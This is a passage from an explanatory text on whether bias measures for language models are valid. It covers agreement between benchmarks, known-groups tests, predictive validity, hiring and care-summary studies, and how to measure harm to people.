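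A control group can reveal a different confound. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* examined tests that count a model as biased if it prefers stereotypical words for a marginalised group. When the researchers put a control group into the same sentences, the models still preferred the stereotypical words, sometimes just as strongly.

 

This 2023 study covered several languages and models, and the control groups showed no significant preference in the opposite direction in any of them. A model might prefer "gentle" to "brave" after "The girl is", but also after "The boy is". The sentiment gap avoids mistaking such a general preference for gender bias because it subtracts the score for male names.

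### Whether different measures agree

If two tests measure the same bias, models that score badly on one should tend to score badly on the other. Delobelle and colleagues checked this for measures of gender and occupation in five older models, including versions of BERT. Three measures adapted from WEAT correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.89, but their correlations with a measure based on the probabilities of words in a blank were between −0.14 and −0.49. A higher score may indicate more bias on some of these measures and less on others, so the signs mean little, but the relationship is weak either way. Five models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

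The three measures that agreed share both a method and a subject, and either could explain the agreement. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table to separate the two. It requires at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods.

Here is an invented table of correlations across 30 models. The constructs are gender bias and race bias. The methods are a decision task, such as choosing whom to promote, and a sentiment gap between names. The figures in bold are correlations between repeated runs of the same measure.

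| | Gender, sentiment | Race, sentiment | Gender, decision | Race, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, sentiment | **0.85** | | | |
| Race, sentiment | 0.68 | **0.82** | | |
| Gender, decision | 0.21 | 0.12 | **0.80** | |
| Race, decision | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.61 | **0.78** |

The bold figures are high, so all four measures are fairly reliable. The two measures of gender bias should therefore correlate strongly if they measure the same thing, but their correlation is only 0.21. Noise explains little of this, since dividing by √(0.85 × 0.80) to estimate the correlation between perfectly reliable measures raises it only to 0.25. The correlation between the two measures of race bias is no higher.

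The sentiment measures of gender and race bias have a correlation of 0.68. Models that are biased against women could also be biased against Black people, but then gender bias in sentiment should also correlate with race bias in decisions, and that correlation is only 0.10. More likely, the sentiment measures share something other than bias against a group, such as a classifier's quirks or how emotionally a model writes. A sentiment gap from this table would be poor evidence about a model's decisions. If the measures worked as hoped, the correlations that are 0.21 and 0.25 here would be larger than the ones that are 0.68 and 0.61.

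With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.53 for the correlation of 0.21, and about 0.42 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.68. A table like this built from only five or ten models would mostly show noise.

Desai and colleagues found much the same pattern in real benchmarks. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared model rankings on the other 48. Rankings on benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning consistently agreed, while correlations between bias benchmarks varied widely and were often near zero or negative. Scores for gender and race on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender on two different benchmarks, so the question format and scoring method mattered more than which group the benchmark was about.

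A company can't choose one gender-bias benchmark and assume that another would have ranked the same models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several things that needn't occur together, and the benchmarks' documentation is often too vague to show which one each is meant to measure.

### When a disagreement is informative

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that researchers can learn from conflicting results. In one study they discuss, models paired male names with surgeons and female names with nurses. In another, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's CVs of similar quality. Both results can be correct, because the tests may measure different constructs or may reveal a boundary condition, a circumstance in which a bias appears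 or disappears.

Morehouse and colleagues sort tests into three levels. Some measure associations, such as which name goes with which job. Others require a decision in an artificial task, such as guessing a person's gender from a description of their work. The rest imitate real use, such as writing a cover letter. Developers may have trained their models to be careful when assessing CVs but not when matching names with jobs, which would explain the conflict.

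Someone could use this argument to excuse any disagreement, including one between two bad tests. Morehouse and colleagues reduce that risk by making predictions that could fail. They predict that tests at the same level should agree more than tests at different levels. Associations should follow real employment figures more closely than the other levels do. Results should differ most between models in areas that developers are likely to have worked on, such as hiring and elections.

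Desai and colleagues found that versions of one benchmark agree with each other. This is compatible with the first prediction but doesn't confirm it, because those versions share a format as well as a level. A fairer test would compare different formats at the same level.

Before looking for a condition that explains why two tests disagree, researchers should check that both are reliable, because noise alone can make them disagree. If both are reliable, researchers can gradually change one test into the other. For example, a model might write gloomier stories about Claire than about Daniel but give them equal appraisals based on a manager's notes. The researcher could add the notes to the story prompt, then ask for an assessment instead of a story, and measure the gap after each change. If adding the notes removes the gap, the model may rely on the name only when it has little other information.

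### Give the measure a bias to find

Agreement between measures is weak evidence of their validity if none of them is known to work. The known-groups test avoids this problem by using models whose relative bias the researcher already knows. For example, a model trained to be more biased should get a higher bias score.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) applied this idea on a large scale. The researchers trained 330 BERT models on sentences in which they controlled how often each occupation appeared with "he" or "she". They checked that the models had learned these associations by having them fill in pronouns in new sentences, then used the models to evaluate bias metrics.

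*Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) added a control for general inaccuracy. The researchers took models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and trained them on wrong answers, only some of which followed gender stereotypes. A good measure should rank these models by their share of stereotyped errors, and should not rate a model as biased just because it makes many other errors.

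For the claim about female names, a researcher could make five copies of an open model and train each on a different set of stories. In the first set, stories about women and men would be equally positive. In the others, the researcher would rewrite 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the stories about women to be more negative. The sentiment gap, measured as the score for women minus the score for men, should fall from each copy to the next. A sixth copy, trained on stories that are gloomy about everyone, should have a gap close to the first copy's.

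A seventh copy could learn to write warm stories in which women are sweet, helpless and grateful for men's advice. Its sentiment gap would probably favour women. The metric would have measured sentiment correctly, but it would be seriously wrong as a measure of demeaning text.

A planted bias is usually cruder than one that a model picks up from ordinary text, so a measure that fails this test has little chance of detecting subtler bias, and even one that passes may miss it. The company can run a version of this test without training a model by instructing its chatbot to understate women's achievements in a tenth of the drafts, then in a fifth, and checking whether the competence gap grows. If the measure can't detect understatement that the company asked for, a gap near zero in the ordinary drafts is not good evidence that those drafts are unbiased.

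## Test whether the measure predicts bias in use

A sentiment gap can pass every check so far and still not help anyone choose a model. Suppose the appraisal company can buy any of twelve chatbots, and someone suggests the one whose stories about Claire and Daniel have the smallest gap. That would be sensible if chatbots with smaller gaps in their stories also wrote fairer appraisals. This property is called predictive validity, and testing for it requires measuring the appraisals too.

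### How to set up the comparison

The company first names the application, which here is drafting appraisals. It then measures the competence gap in each chatbot's appraisals. Finally, it calculates the correlation between the twelve competence gaps and the twelve sentiment gaps.

The two measurements have to be independent. If one classifier scores both the stories and the appraisals, and it misreads one chatbot's style, the error will affect both gaps and make them seem to agree. Using the same few names in both can have a similar effect, because a chatbot with an odd association for one name may show it in both. The company should also compare the signs of the gaps, not only their sizes. Otherwise, a chatbot that was harsher on women in stories and on men in appraisals would look consistent.

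### Word embeddings and the software built on them

For years, researchers tried to remove bias from word embeddings on the assumption that software built on them would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had checked. (Goldfarb-Tarrant later led the survey of 90 bias tests.)

They trained embeddings with two common programs, word2vec and fastText, then made them more or less biased by either removing selected sentences from the training text or moving the finished vectors. After each change they recalculated the WEAT effect size, built an application on the new vectors and measured the application's bias. One application did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The others detected hate speech on Twitter, in English and in Spanish. Application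 bias was the difference between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

No relationship between WEAT and application bias held in every case. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with application bias for word2vec and no significant one for fastText. In Spanish hate-speech detection, gender bias had no positive correlation with WEAT under any conditions. Even with unaltered vectors, the direction of the bias could differ between the two programs. In English, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

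Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT and the coreference test had measured different biases. The WEAT word lists were about careers and family, or science and the arts, while the coreference test was about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao replaced the WEAT lists with words from the coreference test and made 45 versions of the embeddings. WEAT's correlations with coreference bias rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists.

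That is a large improvement, but the researchers had also altered the embeddings with lists expanded from the same job words, so each alteration directly affected what both tests measured. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system still performed noticeably better on stereotypical sentences, so a zero score did not mean the application was fair.

Matching the words helped little for hate speech. The correlations for gender were between −0.14 and 0.33, even though the lists now contained hateful words from the tweets. Hate speech detection is closer than coreference to a sentiment test, which links names to negative words. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the word's vector affects the result less than it does in coreference, where the system only has to link a pronoun to a job.

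*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar sensitivity in a different internal measure of bias. The measure had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias when they calculated the measure on another dataset.

### Short tests and longer tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a short test of a language model predicts what it writes at length. In the short test, they compared the probabilities of male words, such as "he", and female words, such as "she", after a prompt such as "accountant is". They call tests like this "trick tests". The longer tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary customer for product designers, and a paragraph for people learning English. All the tasks used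 the same 40 occupations.

The researchers calculated three measures for every task. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, skew is the overall lean towards men, and stereotype is the tendency to match the majority gender in each job. The table gives the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
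|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the short test and the longer tasks is 0.12. The least biased model on the short test was not the least biased on the longer task in any of the nine comparisons. Random guessing among the seven models would miss all nine about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the short test did no better than guessing, but there is no sign that it did worse. The longer tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18.

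Seven models is a very small sample, and they weren't independent, since three were sizes of Llama 2 and four were sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. GPT-4 and Mixtral did the longer tasks, but the researchers couldn't get the word probabilities needed for the short test. All three measures also concern which gender appears in the text, so a sentiment gap could predict bias in use better or worse than they did.

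### Why another team found strong transfer

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In one, a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients". They first had each model continue a text about who the pronoun referred to, then asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

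Within each model, the figures from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.94. It was still at least 0.92 when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or embrace misogyny.

These correlations are across occupations, so they mean that a model keeps the same pattern of stereotypes, but the amount of bias can still change a lot. In the invented example below, a positive figure means that the model links the job with men.

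| Occupation | Model A, before prompting | Model A, after | Model B, before prompting | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −40 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Editor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanic | +40 | +10 | +20 | +20 |

The correlation within each model is 1. But A is twice as biased as B on the first test and half as biased in use, so anyone who chose B based on that test would have chosen the wrong model.

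Something similar happened in the real data. With a plain multiple-choice prompt, the average size of Llama 3 70B's bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10, while the correlation was 0.94. Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models before prompting, at 36.9 points, but the second least biased, at 25.7, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

The choice of unit can't be the whole explanation, because Lum and colleagues also compared occupations within the Llama 2 models and still found little correlation. It probably matters more that Mackraz and colleagues used the same sentences and formula both times, whereas a bedtime story has little in common with the words "accountant is". Katô and Miyao's result is consistent with this. What happens between the two measurements also matters, since the embedding studies trained new software on top of the vectors, while prompting leaves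 the model unchanged.

The same team extended the work in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). The pattern held in models that had not been trained to follow instructions, with correlations of at least 0.96. In a question-answering test of other characteristics, the minimum correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. But people don't use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions about pronouns, and the studies don't show whether the same stereotypes would appear in an appraisal.

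### Hiring as a worked case

Hiring has a fairly clear desired outcome, since two candidates with the same CV should have the same chance. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's, for each of 700 job descriptions in 70 professions. Rozado then repeated each comparison with the names swapped, for a total of 30,800 choices.

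The 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time overall, and every model favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels, the preference disappeared, so the names must have caused it. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%.

The swapping makes 56.9% easier to interpret. A model that ignores names and judges consistently picks the same CV twice, and so picks the woman once. The excess over 50% comes from pairs in which one gender won both times. If women won both times in a share $s$ of the pairs and men in a share $t$, the women's overall share is

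$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-t}{2} = 0.569,$$

so $s - t$ is 13.8%. In at least about one pair in seven, the model changed its choice of CV and picked the woman each time.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model's difference was statistically significant. If a model chose whichever CV it would have rated higher, it would choose women roughly 53% of the time.

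Ties may explain why the real figure was higher. The CVs in each pair were deliberately similar, so many would get the same rating, and a model that has to choose must break the tie some other way. The order of the CVs had an even larger effect than gender, with the first candidate winning 63.5% of the time. Names might matter less when one candidate is clearly better, but the experiment didn't test this, and its CVs were written by AI models.

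Gerszberg and colleagues tested models on real CVs. Overall, the older models they tested were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV. Most of these models also rated women as more qualified but offered them less pay. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across industries, but it reached 11 cents for Mistral in consulting. Asking the models to explain their answers, or to uphold diversity and fairness, did not reliably reduce the bias.

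The clearest evidence of bias against women in these experiments concerns pay; neither study found a general preference for hiring men. Pay may also deserve more attention in newer models, since *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova et al., 2025) found pronounced bias when models were asked for advice on negotiating a salary. Some studies of other tasks also found that models disadvantaged women. Rozado cites work in which ChatGPT and LLaMA recommended secretarial jobs to women more often than to men.

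### What a sentiment gap would have predicted

Neither Rozado nor Gerszberg and colleagues measured a sentiment gap, but we can work out how each possible result would have done.

| Sentiment gap | Natural prediction | How it compares with the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Models disadvantage women | Right about pay in most of the older models, wrong about who gets the job |
| Near zero | Models treat women and men alike | Nearly right about single ratings, wrong about paired choices and pay |
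| Above zero | Models favour women | Right about who gets the job, wrong about pay in most of the older models |

No row is right for every decision, because the direction of bias differs between decisions. A sentiment gap could still help predict one kind of decision if the models with the most positive gaps also chose women most often. Someone could test this by measuring the gap in Rozado's 22 models with new names and prompts.

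*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both an association and a decision, although for class instead of gender. It tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and others merely common. For the association, each model divided 100 points among levels of social status, such as the prestige of the university someone with that surname would attend. For the decision, each model scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid.

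Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status, but the surname changed its decisions by only 0.01 of a score point. In five of the eight models, the results ruled out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20.

Associations may affect decisions mainly when the model has little other evidence, which would fit several of these results. The applicants' profiles in X's study contained explicit evidence of merit, so the models could decide without relying on the surname. On WinoBias with the multiple-choice prompt, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 7 points in sentences with a grammatical clue to the pronoun's meaning and 49 in sentences without one. Rozado's CVs were similar, so they gave the models little evidence for choosing between them. If this explanation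 is right, a sentiment gap from nearly empty prompts will overstate the bias in appraisals based on detailed notes, but it might predict bias much better when a manager types only two lines.

### How many models a correlation needs

The correlation of 0.20 comes from eight models, and a correlation from so few is very imprecise. To calculate an approximate 95% interval, convert the correlation $r$ to

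$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of models, and convert both results back. For $r = 0.5$ and ten models, $z$ is 0.549 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{7} = 0.741$. The limits for $z$ are −0.192 and 1.290, which correspond to correlations of −0.19 and 0.86.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
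| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

For X's correlation, the interval is about −0.59 to 0.79. The intervals for the highest and lowest correlations that Lum and colleagues found, 0.57 and −0.39, overlap from −0.32 to 0.51. Their results therefore can't establish that short tests are useless, but anyone who relies on a short test does so without evidence from these models. Intervals for models from the same family should be wider still, because the formula assumes independent cases.

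Noise in the measures makes a real relationship look weaker. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Suppose the sentiment gap has a reliability of 0.6, the gap in appraisals has a reliability of 0.7, and the true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation will be about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.42} = 0.52$. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. Only about a third of studies this size would find a significant correlation, even though the true correlation is strong.

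Adding names, templates and continuations makes each model's score more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of models being compared. With the company's twelve chatbots, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.83, which is too wide to justify choosing a product by its sentiment gap.

A correlation can also be low because there is hardly any disparity to predict. When nearly every model's decisions are close to fair, as in X's study, the small remaining differences are mostly noise. The effect sizes are then more informative than the correlation.

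### Change the association and watch the behaviour

Even with a strong correlation, a developer wouldn't know what to fix. Models trained on more sexist text might write both gloomier stories about Claire and worse appraisals of her, without either causing the other. The sentiment gap would then be a useful warning, but reducing it might not improve the appraisals.

Swapping Claire for Daniel tests whether the name affects the text. To test whether the measured association affects the appraisals, a researcher has to change the association. The researcher could use the copies of an open model from the known-groups test, since each was trained on stories with a different share of negative text about women. The researcher would first confirm that the sentiment gap had changed as intended and that every copy could still write a competent appraisal. Each copy would then write appraisals from the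 same notes. If the competence gap rose and fell with the sentiment gap, the association would probably be a cause of the competence gap. If only the sentiment gap changed, reducing it would improve the score without narrowing the competence gap.

Training can also change appraisals in other ways, for example by teaching the model to praise women whatever the task, so it helps to change the association in two different ways. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments on English hate speech, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gender difference in recall when they moved the finished vectors, but a moderate negative correlation when they changed the training text instead. If WEAT measured the cause of the bias, the correlation shouldn't have depended on which method they used.

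A model's behaviour can also change while the learned association presumably stays the same. Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This cut Llama 3 8B's average bias from 28 points to 9, while irrelevant statements, such as that most people are awake, left it at about 29. The correlation with the model's original bias changed from 0.98 to −0.47. The prompt hadn't altered the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so a test of the original association would have predicted the prompted model's behaviour poorly. Statements with "all" instead of "most" worked less well in this model, and in Falcon they left the correlation at 0.87.

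They also made a first attempt to intervene inside the models. A few attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word, were especially biased, and steering them partly reduced the bias. They present this work as exploratory and make no causal claim about their main results.

Although the company can't retrain its vendor's chatbot or examine its internals, it has one application and access to the notes, so it can measure the appraisals directly. That takes less effort than validating a sentiment gap as a substitute. A developer who doesn't know how customers will use a model has more reason to look for a score that predicts bias in use. The developer would have to test that score on several applications, because Lum and colleagues found that the models ranked differently even across three fairly similar writing tasks.

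## Test the measure against harm to people

Suppose the appraisal company has measured its chatbot's drafts directly and found that they describe women as slightly less competent than men when the notes are identical. The company still doesn't know whether any employee is worse off as a result.

Suppose 200 women work there and, because of their names, 12 of them get drafts that fall below the standard for promotion (all figures are invented). Managers notice and correct seven of those drafts. The committee would have promoted two of the other five women if it had read fair drafts, so the gap has caused two lost promotions. If managers signed every draft unread, the same gap would cause about five.

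### Decide what would count as harm

The company's specification names two harms, lost promotions and belittling drafts, and each needs its own measure. A promotion counts as lost if the committee denies it but would have granted it had the same notes produced a draft under a male name. A belittling draft harms an employee when she reads it, even if she gets the promotion, so counting lost promotions would miss that harm. The company also has to decide who judges whether a draft is belittling and how many judges must agree, and it should do so before anyone sees the results.

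*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is the distress people report. Either can occur without the other, and they require different evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
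|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people whom the output describes or addresses | Whether they find it demeaning, and why | Effects they never notice, such as a lost promotion |
| Judgement by experts | Whether a professional expects the wording to change a decision | What professionals do when they are busy, and any bias they share |
| Experiments on readers or users | Whether the output changes what people believe, decide or write | Slow effects, and anything outside the artificial task |
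| Records of real outcomes | Whether people got less care, pay or promotion | The cause, because other things change at the same time |

### What people find harmful

Most of the patterns researchers can detect in a model's writing don't strike people as harmful. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as gender or income, and the researchers recorded what else the model made up. They kept a pairing if it was statistically reliable and at least twice as common as chance would predict. They then asked 247 people in the UK whether each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype. Pooling the stories across languages, the researchers found 784 pairings and classed only 118 (15%) as harmful. One of these was the link between women and administrative jobs, which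 three of the models made.

The panel also judged whether each pattern was common in real life. The researchers treat this as a separate question because an accurate pattern can still do harm when models repeat it constantly. Describing pensioners as retired is accurate and harmless. Describing poor characters as having little schooling may also match the statistics, but the panel considered it harmful.

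Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between researchers' assumptions and public opinion. They studied mistakes by photo-search software, such as answering a search for "oven" with a picture of a woman and no oven. They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked to women or men. More than half the participants agreed on only 13 objects, including handbags and ties. Nobody chose the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards as a stereotype.

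Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different mistakes, from 0 to 9. Women rated mistakes that reinforced a stereotype about 1.1 points higher than neutral mistakes, while men's ratings barely differed. In a larger study of 300 people, men were more upset by mistakes that violated a stereotype, particularly when the software wrongly detected lipstick or a skirt on a man. Wang and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and they argue that developers should give such complaints less weight. Ratings show who is upset and by what, but someone still has to judge whether their reasons are good.

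### Chatbots that know the user's name

People can't rate millions of private conversations, so Eloundou and colleagues used a model instead in their study of users' names. They took the first message from real chats, attached a female or male name to the user, and generated new answers. GPT-4o then compared an answer for a woman with one for a man and judged whether giving each answer to that gender would amount to a harmful stereotype.

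One user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot assumes education half the time for Ashley and 5% of the time for Anthony. The probability that a random pair of answers fits the stereotype, with education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony, is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The probability of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The researchers' score is the first probability minus the second, or 0.45. If the name made no difference, the two probabilities would be equal and the score would be zero, however often a stereotyped pair came up by chance.

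The rater, GPT-4o, also needed correcting. When the prompt showed which answer had gone to which gender, GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful. It often gave the same rating after the researchers swapped the genders, which is a contradiction. Hiding the genders largely solved the problem. GPT-4o's gender ratings then had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating on 50 pairs of answers to public prompts, and it made little difference whether the human raters were women or men. The correlations for stereotypes about race were lower, between 0.34 and 0.75.

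GPT-4o mini's average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% in every broad area, such as education or employment. Rates were highest in open-ended tasks, especially writing a story. Of the six models, the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worst. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers.

These rates measure how often a rater considers an answer stereotyped, and no user was asked whether an answer had hurt them. Users would also struggle to notice a difference, because a user named Ashley doesn't see the answer given to a user named Anthony. The method also can't detect harm that comes from how women and men phrase their questions, because it changes only the name.

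### The care-records study

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) studies a use of language models in which wording can harm people fairly directly. Social workers in England write long notes about older people who need care, and some councils now use language models to summarise these notes. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less care if a summary understates her needs.

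Rickman started with assessments from a London council and removed duplicates and any record that would stop making sense with the gender changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy. This left 617 records of people with an average age of 82. Llama 3 produced a version of each with the gender swapped, and software checked that nothing else had changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024.

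Rickman compared the summaries by sentiment, by how often they used words from lists on themes such as physical health, and by the frequency of individual words. Rickman discarded one of the three sentiment classifiers because it gave different scores to the original records and their gender-swapped copies. That left SiEBERT, a general sentiment classifier, and a regard classifier.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures, BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table compares Gemma's word counts with Llama 3's.

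| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Rickman found "unable" 373 times in summaries about men and 276 times in those about women, and "complex" 167 times against 105. "Despite" was more common for women, often in statements that a woman was managing despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman with the same record was described as independent "despite her limitations". In another, the man's delirium, chest infection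 and Covid-19 were replaced with "health complications" for the woman.

A check for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mainly from omissions from the summaries about women. The test on themes probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats every word as independent even though each record contributed several summaries. But Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 artificial case notes.

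Both sentiment classifiers also detected a difference in Gemma, scoring its summaries about women as more positive. SiEBERT's gap was 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regard gap was 0.007. Anyone testing the claim about negative sentiment and female names would have concluded that Gemma favoured women. In a care assessment, however, people get help because of the bad news about them. The sentiment scores were right about the tone, but the more positive tone was likely to harm women. The theme and word counts showed what was missing.

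Rickman did not observe any effect on care, because no social worker read the summaries. Rickman expects the summaries to matter most when the reader doesn't know the person, for example when a manager decides which new case is most urgent. A later visit should correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of them.

To test the next step, a researcher could give social workers one summary of each record, randomly choosing the female or the male version, and ask how soon they would visit and how many hours of care they would arrange. Social workers who read the full record would provide a reference point, since the summaries about men might overstate need. But social workers may also be biased. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a study of AI-written nursing care, notes that labelling female patients "demanding" may skew decisions about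 treating their symptoms. If the social workers already discount women's complaints, they may not notice when a summary does the same.

### Whether output changes what people think and write

Wang and colleagues also tested for pragmatic harm. They showed 600 people a page of photo-search results that contained mistakes and measured their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. Some saw women wrongly labelled with a stereotypical object such as an oven, some saw men wrongly labelled with the same object, and some saw women wrongly labelled with a neutral object such as a bowl. Participants answered questions about who does the housework and how competent women are, filled in a short scale of benevolent sexism, and wrote tags and captions for pictures.

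After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant effect on any of these measures. With at most about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. One page of search results is also little exposure compared with a lifetime of seeing women linked with ovens. Earlier experiments that the researchers cite found small changes in people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Another found effects for obscure occupations, such as wig-making, that people had few existing beliefs about.

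Together with the ratings, these results mean that the mistakes upset women without measurably changing what anyone believed about them, so a company that looked only for changes in belief would have found no harm.

People may respond differently when a model helps them write. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a phone. Most saw up to three suggestions for the next word. For each story, the suggestions either followed a stereotype, for example by making a doctor a man, or went against it. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for each female one.

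| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions follow the stereotype | Suggestions go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Suggestions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference, but only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Suggestions that contradicted the stereotype made a large difference, though men still outnumbered women even when every suggestion pointed to a woman. Writers often ignored those suggestions and typed their own words.

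The share of women in a model's suggestions is therefore a poor guide to the share in the finished stories. About 26% of US detectives are women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model whose suggestions matched that figure would lead to stories in which 18% of detectives were women. To get 26% in the stories, the model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time.

In some scenarios, the suggestions also led people to portray female characters more positively but with less agency. Measured by the sentiment gap, this would count as a result in women's favour. The study examined only what people wrote, so it doesn't show whether the stories harmed any reader.

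### Records of real outcomes

Records are the only one of the four kinds of evidence that can show that people actually lost something. Van der Wal's first example is the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for identifying and prosecuting witches that appeared in 1487. About 80% of the people who died in Europe's witch hunts were women. Van der Wal cites historical research which found that cities were more likely to begin witch trials after the manual or similar books were printed nearby. This is evidence that a text contributed to deaths, though printers may also have chosen places where people already feared witches.

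The appraisal company could compare women's promotions before and after it introduced the chatbot, but a new boss or a bad year could also affect promotions. It would learn more by choosing at random which teams get the chatbot. Even then, small harms are hard to detect. If 10% of women are normally promoted each year and the chatbot reduced this to 8%, the company would need about 3,200 women with the chatbot and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It would need even more people to check whether men's promotions had fallen by as much.

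Most companies employ too few women for their own records to reveal a pattern, and a company that waits for evidence of harm in its records has already let the harm happen. Records are therefore most useful for checking, across many employers, whether the harms predicted from expert judgment and experiments occur.

### Precision and recall against judged harm

The company can still check whether its measure picks out the drafts that people consider harmful. In this invented example, the chatbot writes 1,000 pairs of appraisals. Both drafts in a pair are based on the same notes, but one has a female name and the other a male name. A sentiment rule flags a pair if the woman's draft scores at least 0.2 lower than the man's. Women from the company and members of the promotion committee then read all 1,000 pairs without knowing which ones the rule flagged. They judge the woman's draft harmful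 in 40 pairs.

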